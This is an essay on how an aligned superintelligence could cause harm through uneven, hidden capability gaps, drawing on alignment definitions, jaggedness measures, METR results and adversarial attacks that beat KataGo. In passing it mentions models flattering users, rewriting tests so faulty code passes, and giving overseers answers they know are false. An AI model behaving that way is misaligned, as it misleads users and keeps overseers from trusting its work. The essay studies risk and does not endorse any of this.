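# Hidden Capability Gaps: How an Aligned Superintelligence Could Cause Harm Through Technologies Humans Cannot Verify

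## What does it mean for an aligned AI to cause harm by mistake?

An AI system has a hidden capability gap when it is much worse at some kind of task than people would expect from its other abilities, and neither the system nor the people relying on it have noticed. Research on the dangers of advanced AI has mostly dealt with systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend, and with people who use capable systems to do harm. But a highly capable system with a hidden gap might sincerely try to help, design something new at people's request, and get an important part of it wrong without anyone being able to tell.

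The system in question is a superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of ...". This definition excludes programs that beat people only at a bounded set of tasks, a distinction that IEEE's reference page *Hyper Intelligence* also makes. But "virtually all" means a superintelligence could still be mediocre at a few things, and the definition doesn't specify which. Some writers use the word more strictly, for a system that is far better than every human, or as good as it is possible to be, at every cognitive task. Such a system would have no gaps, but people might build less even systems long before they build one like it. *Some AI threats people aren't thinking about*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly argues that "superintelligence"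 covers everything from slightly superhuman to nearly godlike, and that if progress takes years, the earliest examples will spend a good while near the bottom of that range.

### Alignment as a matter of motive

"Aligned" needs as much care as "superintelligence". In 2018 Paul Christiano, a researcher who developed a widely used method of training language models on human feedback, proposed a deliberately narrow definition. An AI system A is aligned with its operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". The definition concerns motive and leaves out knowledge and skill. Christiano's model is a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to do what an employer wants, and who can still go wrong in four ways:

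- The assistant may misread an instruction, or be mistaken about what the employer wants at that moment.
- The assistant may know too little about the world to see that an action has a harmful side effect.
- The assistant may foresee the side effect but know too little about the employer's preferences to recognise it as bad.
- The assistant may set out to build an aligned AI and build an unaligned one by accident.

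Christiano gives the example of an assistant who buys apples for someone who prefers oranges. The assistant is aligned because it was trying to get what the person wanted and only guessed wrong about what that was. Learning more would make the assistant better at the job, but not more aligned.

In later discussion, Christiano accepted that an aligned system could make catastrophic mistakes, and that perfect safety would require, among other things, a perfect understanding of physics. If a system caused a disaster in a high-energy experiment because it didn't understand some piece of physics, that would be a failure of AI safety in general but not of alignment. Christiano also conceded that "trying" is an imprecise word for what a machine does. We can't simply infer a system's motive from the objective its training rewarded, just as evolution selected humans for reproduction without making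 reproduction everyone's aim.

Other researchers use "alignment" more broadly, and under some of their definitions an aligned system cannot do harm by mistake. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) distinguish three meanings in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*. Under "task reliability", a system is misaligned to the extent that its outputs fall short of the most competent ones possible, so every error counts as misalignment. Under "social judiciousness", a system is misaligned if its outputs create or worsen undesirable trends in society, whatever the cause. Only "takeover avoidance", which concerns what a system is optimising for, comes close to Christiano's usage.

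Großmann (2026) points out in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that if a bad outcome is itself evidence of misalignment, the word becomes a catch-all for failure and nobody can test for misalignment separately. This is a good reason to prefer a definition that does not depend on results. Großmann borrows a rule from negligence law, which judges an action by what was knowable beforehand. In one example, an AI system helps a drug company optimise a protein interaction, and the work looks harmless. Later a new pathogen appears that relies on a closely related interaction, and the same capability becomes dangerous. The relevant fact was unknown, or did not yet exist, when the system did the work.

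Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used Christiano's definition to divide the whole problem into motivation (building a system that tries to do what people want) and competence (making it able to succeed). An older approach first specified the behaviour people want and then looked for a way to produce it. Shah's division is appealing partly because humans already manage the motivation half. It is easy to picture a person honestly trying to help someone else, but hard to picture one who could work out the best possible behaviour for someone else's goals. Shah also expected competence failures to cause mostly small problems, though Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, disputed that they are the less urgent half.

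### The argument in five premises

The case for worrying about honest error in a superintelligence has five premises.

1. An aligned system can be wrong. This much follows from Christiano's definition. How often it would be wrong about something that matters is a further question, and the answer depends partly on whether an aligned system would know its own limits and take care.
2. Its abilities may be uneven. The premise fails if a superintelligence would be better than humans at everything.
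3. The weak spots may be hidden, both from people and from the system. The best available evidence is the record of weaknesses that superhuman systems have already shown, and how long those weaknesses went unnoticed. A system that knew its own limits would undercut this premise too.
4. It may produce technologies that people cannot verify. To verify a technology is to establish that it has the properties that matter without relying on the word of whoever produced it. The premise turns on how a technology can pass its tests and still do great harm, on whether people can check a design they could not have made, and on whether other AI systems can do the checking for them. An unsafe successor that an aligned AI builds by mistake would be a special case, in which the unverified technology is itself an AI.
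5. People may deploy the technology widely or irreversibly. This is a matter of human choice, and so of when people should act on advice that nobody can check.

An invented case shows how the premises combine. Suppose people ask a superintelligence for a soil bacterium that lets wheat draw nitrogen from the air, so that farmers no longer need fertiliser. The system tries to help, and it is far better than any human at molecular biology, but it is only ordinary at predicting how microbes spread and compete in wild soil over decades. Nobody has noticed this weakness because people have tested its biology only in the laboratory. The design contains thousands of interacting changes that no biologist can follow, and the trial fields do well for three seasons. Farmers on every continent then sow seed treated with the bacterium, which nobody can afterwards remove from the environment.

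The danger shrinks if any one of these conditions is missing. Had people known of the weakness, they could have brought in ecologists. A method of checking the design might have exposed the flaw, and a release confined to one island would have limited the damage. The argument therefore needs all five premises to hold at once, which makes it weaker for any single invention than a list of plausible steps may suggest. But the risk grows with the number of inventions. If each new technology has a probability *q* of carrying a serious flaw that nobody detects, and the flaws are independent, the probability of at least one among *n* technologies is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. With *q* at one in a thousand and *n* at a thousand, that comes to about 63 per cent. Großmann also argues that rare failures can add up to a substantial risk at large scale. Independence is a strong assumption, though, because flaws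 that stem from the same hidden gap would tend to appear together in every product that draws on the missing skill.

*Some AI threats people aren't thinking about* gives one of several versions of this argument. It distinguishes "intelligence", the ability to set and reach a goal, from "wisdom", the ability to judge the consequences of reaching it. Wisdom in this sense is a capability. A child who eats a whole jar of cookies doesn't mean to harm themselves, but cannot foresee the stomach ache. The more a system can change the world, the more of this foresight it needs, and its foresight is not guaranteed to grow as fast as its power.

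In the discussion of the essay *Superintelligent AI will make mistakes*, its author feared that a superintelligence will kill people by accident, perhaps through very advanced physics, and that people will be unable to recognise its errors. One commenter replied that mistakes would almost disappear above some extreme level of ability, because such a system would build its picture of the world from simulations made of many identical parts, which need far less data to get right than a model fitted directly to observations. But the commenter agreed that a clever and unwise system would be dangerous before that point. Much of their disagreement is about how long the dangerous stage would last and what people would let a system do during it.

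### Error, hostile goals and misuse

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a long statement of Google DeepMind's approach, sort the ways in which AI can do harm largely by asking who, if anyone, has bad intent. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly a system with human-level ability across a wide range of tasks.) Leaving aside what they term structural risks, where the harm comes from many parties interacting and no single one is at fault, their scheme looks like this:

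| Kind of harm | Does the user intend harm? | Does the system knowingly go against its developer's intent? | Example from Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Yes | Not necessarily | A hacker gets help with attacks on critical infrastructure |
| Misalignment | Not necessarily | Yes | A system gives its overseers convincing answers that it knows to be incorrect |
| Mistake | No | No | A system running a power grid overloads a transmission line, unaware that the line needs maintenance |

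The categories can overlap in a single incident, but they differ in what would prevent the harm. Misuse requires no fault in the system. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, the harmful aim comes from the person, and a system that follows instructions correctly changes only how much that person can do. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, since a system that reliably does what people want will also do so for people with terrible aims. Neither keeping bad actors away from the system nor giving it good motives would have prevented the harm to the wheat fields.

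Shah and colleagues judge severe harm from mistakes to be much less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment. They reason that, where there is no adversary, standard safety engineering such as testing should work about as well on AI mistakes as on human ones, which it has already made extremely unlikely to cause severe harm. They therefore leave mistakes out of scope. They also leave the novel risks of superintelligence to future work, and plan for systems that match the top one per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. An honest mistake by a superintelligence falls under both exclusions, and the argument about testing probably doesn't extend to it, because engineers can test one another's designs partly by knowing what tends to go wrong with similar ones. The paper lists four remedies for mistakes: more capable systems, no deployment where the stakes are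 extreme, "shields" that verify the safety of an AI's actions, and deployment in stages. Making a system more capable helps with a hidden gap only if the improvement happens to close that gap, and a shield can check only for dangers that somebody has specified.

Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the fundamental danger of artificial superintelligence (ASI) is the power it would confer, which means a mistake could do great harm whatever anyone's motives. In his view, a "rogue" system escaping control is only one way for that power to do damage. A system that understands the world well enough to produce great benefits will also discover related, dangerous truths, much as quantum mechanics led to modern materials and medicine and helped lead to nuclear weapons. Undiscovered technologies may include what Nielsen calls a "recipe for ruin", something cheap and easy to make that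 could kill most of humanity. Nobody yet knows of one, but if one exists, a superintelligence could bring forward its discovery by centuries, and control over the system would not by itself make people safe.

Nielsen rejects some readers' view that this is a warning about misuse, although the scenario Nielsen develops at most length involves a doomsday cult asking for a virus. Two shorter examples are closer to honest error. Researchers once accidentally engineered a strain of mousepox that could kill even mice vaccinated against the disease. Other scientists, out of curiosity, took early steps towards mirror bacteria, organisms whose molecules would all be mirror images of the natural ones. Many of them later publicly abandoned the work because they concluded that such bacteria might evade immune defences and spread unchecked. A system that was superb at building cells but poor at immunology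 might have missed that danger and carried on.

### Incompetence that is really misalignment

An AI's apparent mistake can come from misalignment rather than a lack of skill. The blog post *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment* gives the example of a military drone that shoots a child. The drone may be unable to aim or to interpret its camera footage. But if all the soldiers in its training data wore hats and all the civilians were bareheaded, training may have produced a drone that aims well but targets hats. The post explains language models' "hallucinations", in which they confidently make things up, in the same way. Training rewards a guess that turns out right and gives nothing for "I don't know", so a model guesses even when it could have admitted doubt. The post also describes flattering users and rewriting tests so that faulty code passes as cases where models apply their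 skills to the wrong goal.

If this diagnosis is right, many familiar AI failures are poor evidence about what an aligned system would get wrong. But the diagnosis can be taken too far. One reader of the post asked why, on this view, any departure from ideal behaviour, even ordinary buggy code, should not count as misalignment. If it did, "misalignment" would mean a failure of what Jha and colleagues call task reliability, and we could no longer use the term to distinguish motive from skill.

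Changing the circumstances is one way to tell whether a system has the wrong goal or lacks a skill. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a game-playing system that researchers rewarded for picking up a coin. The coin at first appeared in one particular place, and the system learned to go there. The system can navigate the game, but moving the coin shows that it was pursuing something else. A system that lacks a skill will fail wherever the task requires that skill, however researchers arrange the rewards.

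The pattern of errors is also informative, but it is an unreliable way to tell mistakes from misalignment when capability gaps are hidden. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) splits error into two parts, error = bias² + variance, where bias is a consistent lean towards a particular wrong answer and variance is scatter among answers. If the correct value is 10, a system that always answers 13 has a bias of 3 and no variance, so its mean squared error is 9. A system that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half has no bias and a variance of 9, so its mean squared error is also 9. The paper likens consistent failures to misalignment and scattered failures to industrial accidents. However, a false belief can cause errors as consistent as those caused by a wrong goal. For example, an engineer who has memorised the wrong strength for a grade of steel will err in the same direction on every bridge.

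A better way to tell a mistake from misalignment is to check whether the system internally represented the problem. Shah and colleagues distinguish the two by whether the system causes harm knowingly, but they count an instinctive bias learned in training as knowing, which blurs the distinction somewhat. If researchers find that a model's internal activity represents a statement as doubtful while its output presents it as certain, the fault lies in what training taught the model to aim for. If they find no trace of doubt, ignorance is the more likely explanation. Researchers can also give the system the missing fact. A system that was trying to help will then change its design, while one with some other goal has no such reason to, though it might pretend to. But this test requires someone to know the missing fact, and with a hidden gap nobody does until the harm has begun.

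## Would a superintelligence be better than humans at everything?

People who expect a superintelligence to be better than humans at everything often picture intelligence as a single scale, with mice near the bottom, humans further up, and a superintelligence far above both. A system that got high enough on this scale would pass human ability in every field at about the same time. It would then have no gaps left by the time it could design technologies that people cannot understand, and the premise that its abilities may be uneven would be false.

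*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) traces this "linear model" through several decades of writing about AI. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass every intellectual activity of any human. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. The inventor Ray Kurzweil described progress as "narrow" systems, such as chess programs, gradually broadening until they become as flexible as people. Bostrom wrote of a machine that first reaches the human baseline, then matches the combined intellect of humanity, and later leaves it far behind. The linear model concerns ranking rather than speed, but anyone who predicts that intelligence will grow exponentially needs something like it, because only a quantity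 can grow exponentially.

The model seems natural because it roughly fits people. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* points out that one skill in a person often predicts similar skills, but in AI it often doesn't. A student who can solve a hard equation can almost certainly count fruit. But in 2025 researchers at Apple took simple word problems from a popular mathematics test and added irrelevant details, such as a remark that five of the kiwis someone had picked were smaller than average. Every model they tested did substantially worse. Newer models may well handle this trick, but the result shows that a judgement that would be safe about a person can be wrong about a machine.

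### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that "human-level" is a poor unit of measurement. The standard shifts over time; for example, people stopped treating chess as a peak of intellect once machines mastered it. The standard is also vague. Placing a system on the scale would require listing every type of task, weighting each one and combining the scores. One scheme might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, and an equally plausible scheme might give it a very different number. The standard also favours whatever humans are good at. Humans learn languages easily, but they read slowly and have very limited working memories.

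Chilson and Schwitzgebel also doubt that the scale measures anything real. Picking out objects in a cluttered room takes complex processing, but there is no obvious reason to measure that ability and a talent for word puzzles on the same scale. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. Intelligence is more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. There are many of both and no neutral way to weight them, so a single number leaves out most of the information about what a system can do.

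They call the typical human pattern of strengths and weaknesses "familiar intelligence", and expect AI to be "strange intelligence", which may be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others, and may make surprising errors even where it excels. One of their examples is that researchers can alter a photograph in ways no person would notice and cause an image classifier, a program that labels pictures, to mislabel it completely. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed that classifiers making these errors were responding consistently to real features of the images that people cannot see, although critics had taken the errors as proof that the programs understood nothing. Humans have blind spots too, such as optical illusions, which might look ridiculous to a creature that did not share them. Bizarre errors therefore don't show that a system lacks intelligence, and a system that does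 brilliant work in one field may still make them in another.

A superintelligence might still have no gaps. Even if abilities form a long list instead of a single number, a system could beat humans on every item, and people could recognize this without deciding how much each item matters. But enough progress doesn't guarantee this, as it would if all abilities were on a single scale. Superiority at the first thousand items is little evidence of superiority at the next one unless the skills have something in common, and one exception is enough to make a gap. Chilson and Schwitzgebel go further and predict that humans will probably keep some advantages for as long as AI's architecture differs from the brain's. This prediction doesn't follow from their definition, and developers are working to remove several of the advantages they list, such as manual dexterity and the interpretation of everyday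 scenes.

Even researchers who want a single scale for AI capability have trouble constructing one. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that there is no good "y-axis" for it. A one-point gain on a benchmark, unlike a one-degree rise in temperature, can mean a tiny improvement in real ability or an enormous one. Scores can usually rank models, but they don't show how far apart the models are.

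The evaluation organisation METR rates AI systems by their "time horizon", the length of task that a system completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes, but outside that range difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Extending a system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although each is a tenfold increase.

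### Savants and learners

According to Chilson and Schwitzgebel, the philosopher Susan Schneider uses the term "savant system" for an AI that is superhuman at some tasks and well below ordinary adults at others. Such an AI fits neither the human pattern of abilities nor Bostrom's definition. Schneider puts chatbots in this category. They are much more general than a chess program, but developers would have to make them worse at some things, as well as better at others, to match the human pattern. AI may therefore never pass through a human-like stage, and people waiting for one as a warning could be caught off guard. Chilson and Schwitzgebel consider savant-like systems much more likely than a general superintelligence able to outperform humans at virtually every intellectual task.

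*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that the standard definitions also confuse learning with competence. People call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for already performing well. Learning and competence are so closely connected in humans that one word serves for both, but AI developers routinely separate them. A company can train a model and then release a fixed version that performs without learning further. It can also pool the experience of many copies and release the result as an upgrade. Drexler notes that the two can separate even in a person, since an expert who lost the ability to form long-term memories might still solve problems brilliantly.

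Good and Bostrom both defined superintelligence by competence. But a system could be a superintelligent learner, able to master any subject given suitable data and practice, and still be incompetent at one it has not yet studied. This is partly reassuring, because the gap would close once somebody noticed it and supplied the training, but until then every copy of the released version would have it.

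### Broad by definition

Some people would reply that superintelligence is broad by definition. If predicting how microbes spread counts as a domain of interest, then a system that is only ordinary at it is not a superintelligence, and its mistakes can't be attributed to one.

This reply may be right about the word "superintelligence", but a definition does not show what developers will build. If the reply is right, the same danger comes from a system with a different name. A savant system that could engineer soil bacteria better than any biologist could ruin the wheat fields just as thoroughly.

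Nobody can confirm that a system is better than humans in virtually all domains without testing it in virtually all of them. In practice, people will use the tests they have to decide whether to call a system superintelligent, and a system with a gap that those tests don't reveal would pass.

The reply also depends on measuring a gap against human ability. The gap that matters is between the system's own abilities, so a system that was better than humans at everything could still have one. Suppose a system were ten times better than any human at predicting ecological effects and a million times better at engineering organisms. For inventions that humans could have made anyway, it would be a safer designer than they are. But it could also make organisms whose effects were far harder to predict than those of anything humans have designed, and tenfold better foresight might not be nearly enough.

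### Measuring jaggedness

People usually call this unevenness "jaggedness". Ethan Mollick and co-authors coined "jagged frontier" in 2023 because AI did some work extremely well and other work badly, in a pattern that did not match how hard people found the work (*The Shape of AI*, One Useful Thing).

*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes a way to measure jaggedness. It uses people as the baseline, so a model with the same strengths and weaknesses as a typical human population counts as smooth. The calculation has two steps.

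1. For each task *i*, take the model's score *xᵢ*, subtract the human average *μᵢ* and divide by the human standard deviation *σᵢ*. The result is a z-score, which gives the model's distance from the human average in units of ordinary human variation. Then clip it so that it cannot go above *C* or below −*C*, where *C* might be 3: z′ᵢ = max(−C, min(C, (xᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ)). Clipping prevents one enormous score, or a task that no human can do at all, from swamping the others.
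2. The jaggedness index *J* is the standard deviation of the clipped scores: J = √[(1/N) Σ(z′ᵢ − z̄′)²], where *N* is the number of tasks and z̄′ is the average clipped score.

A *J* of 0 means the model is equally far above, or equally far below, the human average at every task. The highest possible value is *C*. Morris and colleagues illustrate the method with two Google models and two tests. AIME 2025 is a 15-question mathematics competition, and ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples.

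| Model | Test | Human average | Human standard deviation | Model's score | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | −1.02 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 75% | 0.47 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's average z-score is 0.49. Each of its two scores is about 1.50 from that average, so *J* = 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro has an average of 1.38 and a *J* of 0.91. The newer model is more capable and smoother, mainly because its visual reasoning improved more than its mathematics.

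Two tasks can't show that a model is becoming smoother in general, and Morris and colleagues present the figures only as an illustration. With two tasks, *J* is half the distance between the scores. If both models did badly enough on a third task to score −3, Gemini 2.5 Pro's *J* would be 2.05 and Gemini 3 Pro's would be 2.19, making the newer model the more jagged one. The tests also have maximum scores. A system with perfect marks on both would score 2.50 in mathematics and 1.57 in visual reasoning, so its *J* would be 0.47 even though it had shown no weakness on either test. The human baselines also differ, since the people who sit the AIME are much better at mathematics than the average adult.

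Clipping causes more trouble as systems become more powerful. If *C* is 3, a system that is 3 standard deviations above the human average at microbial ecology and 300 above it at molecular biology scores 3 on both. Its *J* is 0, the value for a perfectly smooth system, even though it is far better at building organisms than at predicting what they will do.

An index that averages over many tasks can also hide a single serious weakness. A system that scores 3 on 999 tasks and −3 on one other has a *J* of about 0.19, much lower than Gemini 3 Pro's. The full list of scores, which Morris and colleagues call a jaggedness profile, would show the bad result only if somebody had thought to include that task.

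The paper also describes a "Golem Problem", named after the clay figure of Jewish folklore that comes to life and carries out orders without judgement. The problem arises when a system has superhuman abilities in a narrow domain but too little "common sense" to operate safely. For example, a model with outstanding scientific reasoning but a poor grasp of context might pursue a narrowly defined objective and fail to anticipate the consequences. However, Morris and colleagues add that a highly jagged system may depend on people to fill in for its weaknesses, which would make it less able than a smooth one to escape human control. Jaggedness might therefore reduce the danger from a misaligned system while increasing the danger of accidents with an aligned one. People can only fill in for weaknesses they know about, so this protection is least useful against hidden gaps.

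### Why gaps may persist

One reason to expect AI to stay uneven comes from how developers train it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever led to the attempts that scored well. This requires a way of scoring the attempts. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, accordingly proposes that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Training works best under five conditions:

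- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes only seconds.
- Developers can check many solutions at once.
- The result of the check closely matches the real quality of the solution.
- The check can rank solutions from better to worse instead of only passing or failing them.

Finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven smaller ones meets all five conditions. Google's AlphaEvolve system has produced new results on similar problems by guessing and checking on a large scale. At the other extreme, anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a moment, but finding out whether it is good for the general population would take years. Wei predicts a "jagged edge of intelligence", with AI much smarter at tasks whose results are easy to verify.

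The wheat example includes both kinds of task. A laboratory can measure within days how much nitrogen a bacterium takes from the air, and can test thousands of strains side by side. But researchers would have to wait thirty years to learn whether the bacterium displaces other soil microbes over that time. Each trial would need its own field, and differences in weather and farming would obscure the result. Training could therefore produce a system that is superb at designing nitrogen-fixing bacteria but much less skilled at forecasting their spread.

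In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, also begins with verification, then adds three other sources of unevenness. First, some work depends on context that is hard to put into a form a model can read. One of Toner's colleagues manages research finances through awkward university portals, and has to know which guidance is out of date and whom to ask for an exception. Second, some settings contain adversaries trying to make the system fail, while a scientist working alone with an AI faces none. Third, physical work differs from purely mental work, though the boundary is less clear than it looks. Toner's husband, a chemist, builds and rebuilds his own equipment, and Toner doubts that an AI with no experience of such tinkering could advise him over a video call as well as a senior scientist with decades in the laboratory.

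Missing context and missing practical experience are both likely to matter for new technologies. For example, what happens to seed after farmers buy it depends on how they store it, what they mix it with and which instructions they ignore. Much of this is not in any document a model could learn from.

If verifier's law is even roughly right, capability gaps will tend to occur where people cannot catch them, because the quick, reliable checks that help train a skill also help people notice when it is missing.

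Some invented numbers show how strong the effect could be. Suppose a system needs 100 skills, starts out weak at all of them, and people can easily check its performance at 80. Training removes 95 per cent of the weaknesses in the easy-to-check skills and half of those in the others, which leaves 4 weaknesses in the first group and 10 in the second. Testers then find and fix 90 per cent of the remaining weaknesses in the first group but only 10 per cent in the second, which leaves an average of 0.4 and 9. The hard-to-check skills are a fifth of the total but contain about 96 per cent of the remaining weaknesses. A long record of passed tests would mostly be evidence about the easy-to-check skills.

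The pattern could be less extreme. Wei notes that preparation can make a task easier to verify, as when a teacher writes an answer key or a programmer writes good test cases. Ecologists could perhaps do the same by collecting records of past species invasions and scoring a model's predictions against them. Training on checkable tasks may also build general habits of reasoning that carry over to tasks that are hard to check. The chance of a smooth superintelligence depends heavily on how far these habits carry over, which is an empirical question.

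### Reaching goals and judging consequences

Verifier's law strengthens the LessWrong argument that a system can become better at reaching goals than at judging their consequences. People can often see quickly whether a system has reached a goal, because the program runs or the crop yield goes up, but they may not find out for decades whether reaching it was a good idea. Training therefore provides plenty of feedback on reaching goals and very little on judging consequences.

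According to the same 2026 post, abilities might not all improve together in an intelligence explosion. AI systems that do AI research might rapidly get better at coding and AI research but fail to improve at some other ability because its results are hard to observe. The post also describes experiments that John Calhoun began in 1958, in which rats had unlimited food and water, but their social behaviour broke down as the enclosures filled up. Calhoun had supplied everything that a short list of a rat's needs would include, though people still dispute what the experiments mean for humans.

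The two skills overlap, because planning largely consists of predicting consequences, and a system with no foresight could not reach any difficult goal. But a planner only has to predict the effects that help or hinder its goal. Someone designing a soil bacterium, for example, must predict the bacterium's effect on wheat, but could meet every design target without predicting its effect on a lake downstream. An aligned system would want to avoid harming the lake, but could still harm it without knowing that it was in danger.

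### Could a superintelligence fill its own gaps?

A system that can improve itself and is trying to help people has good reason to find and fill its gaps, because any relevant weakness makes it less able to help. It would also be better equipped to do this than a human expert. It could test itself on every task with a known answer, read the whole literature of a neglected field, compare its forecasts with events, and ask people to run experiments where data were missing. It could do this in thousands of subjects at once and train an improved version of itself on the results. Drexler equates general intelligence with an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, and for a system with that ability, a gap would only be a subject it had not learned yet.

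Some people who emphasise jaggedness accept that this might happen. Morris and colleagues expect AI to remain jagged, but acknowledge that a sufficiently advanced system might direct its own learning to eliminate its relative weaknesses. Toner thinks AI could remain jagged and still become better than humans at most or all things in the long run.

Developers already look for weak spots in a similar way. In *The Shape of AI*, Mollick borrows the term "reverse salient" from the historian Thomas Hughes, who used it for a single problem holding back a whole technical system. AI companies concentrate on such problems, and models improved rapidly at mathematics once their weakness there had become an obvious obstacle. When Google improved its image generator, its software could suddenly produce whole slide presentations as pictures. Mollick also describes a drawing by Tomas Pueyo in which AI's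 frontier stays jagged but keeps growing until even its lowest points are beyond human ability. Mollick is not convinced, partly because language models do not permanently remember what they learn on the job, which may be harder to fix than researchers expect.

Recent evidence gives considerable support to the case for self-improvement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports METR's latest measurements. The time horizon of the best public models on largely software-based tasks was about an hour in March 2025. It now doubles about every 3.6 months, and has reached as much as 27 hours on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. Models usually match or beat the skilled humans METR tested on coding and optimisation. They are also getting better at tasks that are hard to score, where verifier's law predicts the slowest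 progress.

AI is probably also contributing to its own improvement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined one leading company from the inside, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes the assessment in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). According to this summary, capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). AI doing AI research probably accounted for most of the increase, and METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Given this evidence, it would be unwise to rely on any particular human advantage lasting.

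However, models still do worse on hard-to-score tasks than on others, despite their progress. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. METR (2026) had included a set of rated conceptual arguments in its September evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, so researchers can at least track this kind of judgement from model to model. The failure to design useful tests is especially relevant here, because a system must invent such tests to discover its own gaps. At the current pace, models may soon be able to do this. But if they learn to do it late, they will for a time be able to build things that they cannot properly examine.

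The companies' internal figures are similarly uneven. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and judged which ideas and results were worth pursuing. OpenAI subtitled its November follow-up post "The jagged frontier". *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that agents finished 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs, but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a model after training).

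Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared OpenAI's and Google's own data with the length of tasks that benchmark results predict the same models can complete. At an 80 per cent success rate, the predicted lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam attributes the difference to the messiness of real work. If this is right, a system may be much less capable in actual use than its test results suggest, and the shortfall may vary between kinds of work.

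This evidence all concerns systems well short of superintelligence, and much of the unevenness in it may soon disappear. A more lasting problem for the self-improvement reply is that a system or its makers must notice a gap before they can deliberately fill it. Reverse salients attract attention because they block progress, but a hidden gap may block nothing for years, as when the bacterium passes its trials and the farmers are pleased with it. The system would have to search for weaknesses where nothing seemed to have gone wrong, and its success would depend partly on its calibration, or how well its confidence matches its accuracy. Superhuman Go programs and AI weather models show that even long and intensive training does not guarantee that such a search succeeds.

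A superintelligence might eventually fill all its gaps, but by then people might already have planted its wheat on every continent. Toner compares the development of AI to hot and cold fluid mixing between two plates, where the temperature eventually evens out but intense hot and cold swirls persist for a long time. The first systems able to design technologies beyond human understanding will therefore probably be uneven in their abilities, even if their successors are not. More intelligence would let a system learn more from the data it had, but it could not make a thirty-year field trial finish sooner. The system could simulate the thirty years instead if it already understood soil ecology well enough to build an accurate simulation.

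## What hidden weaknesses have superhuman systems shown?

Some programs have been better than any human in their field for years, so researchers can look back at what weaknesses they had and how long those went unnoticed. The best-studied example is KataGo, which plays the board game Go. Its developer, David Wu, published it in 2019, and many professionals began using it to practise and to analyse their games. In 2022 researchers found a way to beat it that human players could learn.

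### How a weak player beat KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and try to surround territory. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo learned the game by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then looks ahead through the most promising lines of play. Researchers count this search in "visits", each of which is one step of looking ahead. About 64 visits per move are enough to make KataGo superhuman, according to Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*

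Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program, the "adversary", purely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. In training, the adversary could look up how KataGo's network would respond to any position, but it had no access to the network's inner workings. In a game it could only place stones or pass, like any other player. It first learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind. The researchers blocked this trick with a hand-written rule and repeated the training, using about 14 per cent as much computing power as KataGo's own training had needed. The new adversary won in a different way:

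1. It places a small group of stones where KataGo will surround them, so that KataGo's stones form a ring.
2. It gradually surrounds the ring from the outside.
3. KataGo could still save the ring, but its network rates the stones as safe, so it plays elsewhere.
4. The adversary fills the last empty point next to the ring and captures all of it, which decides the game.

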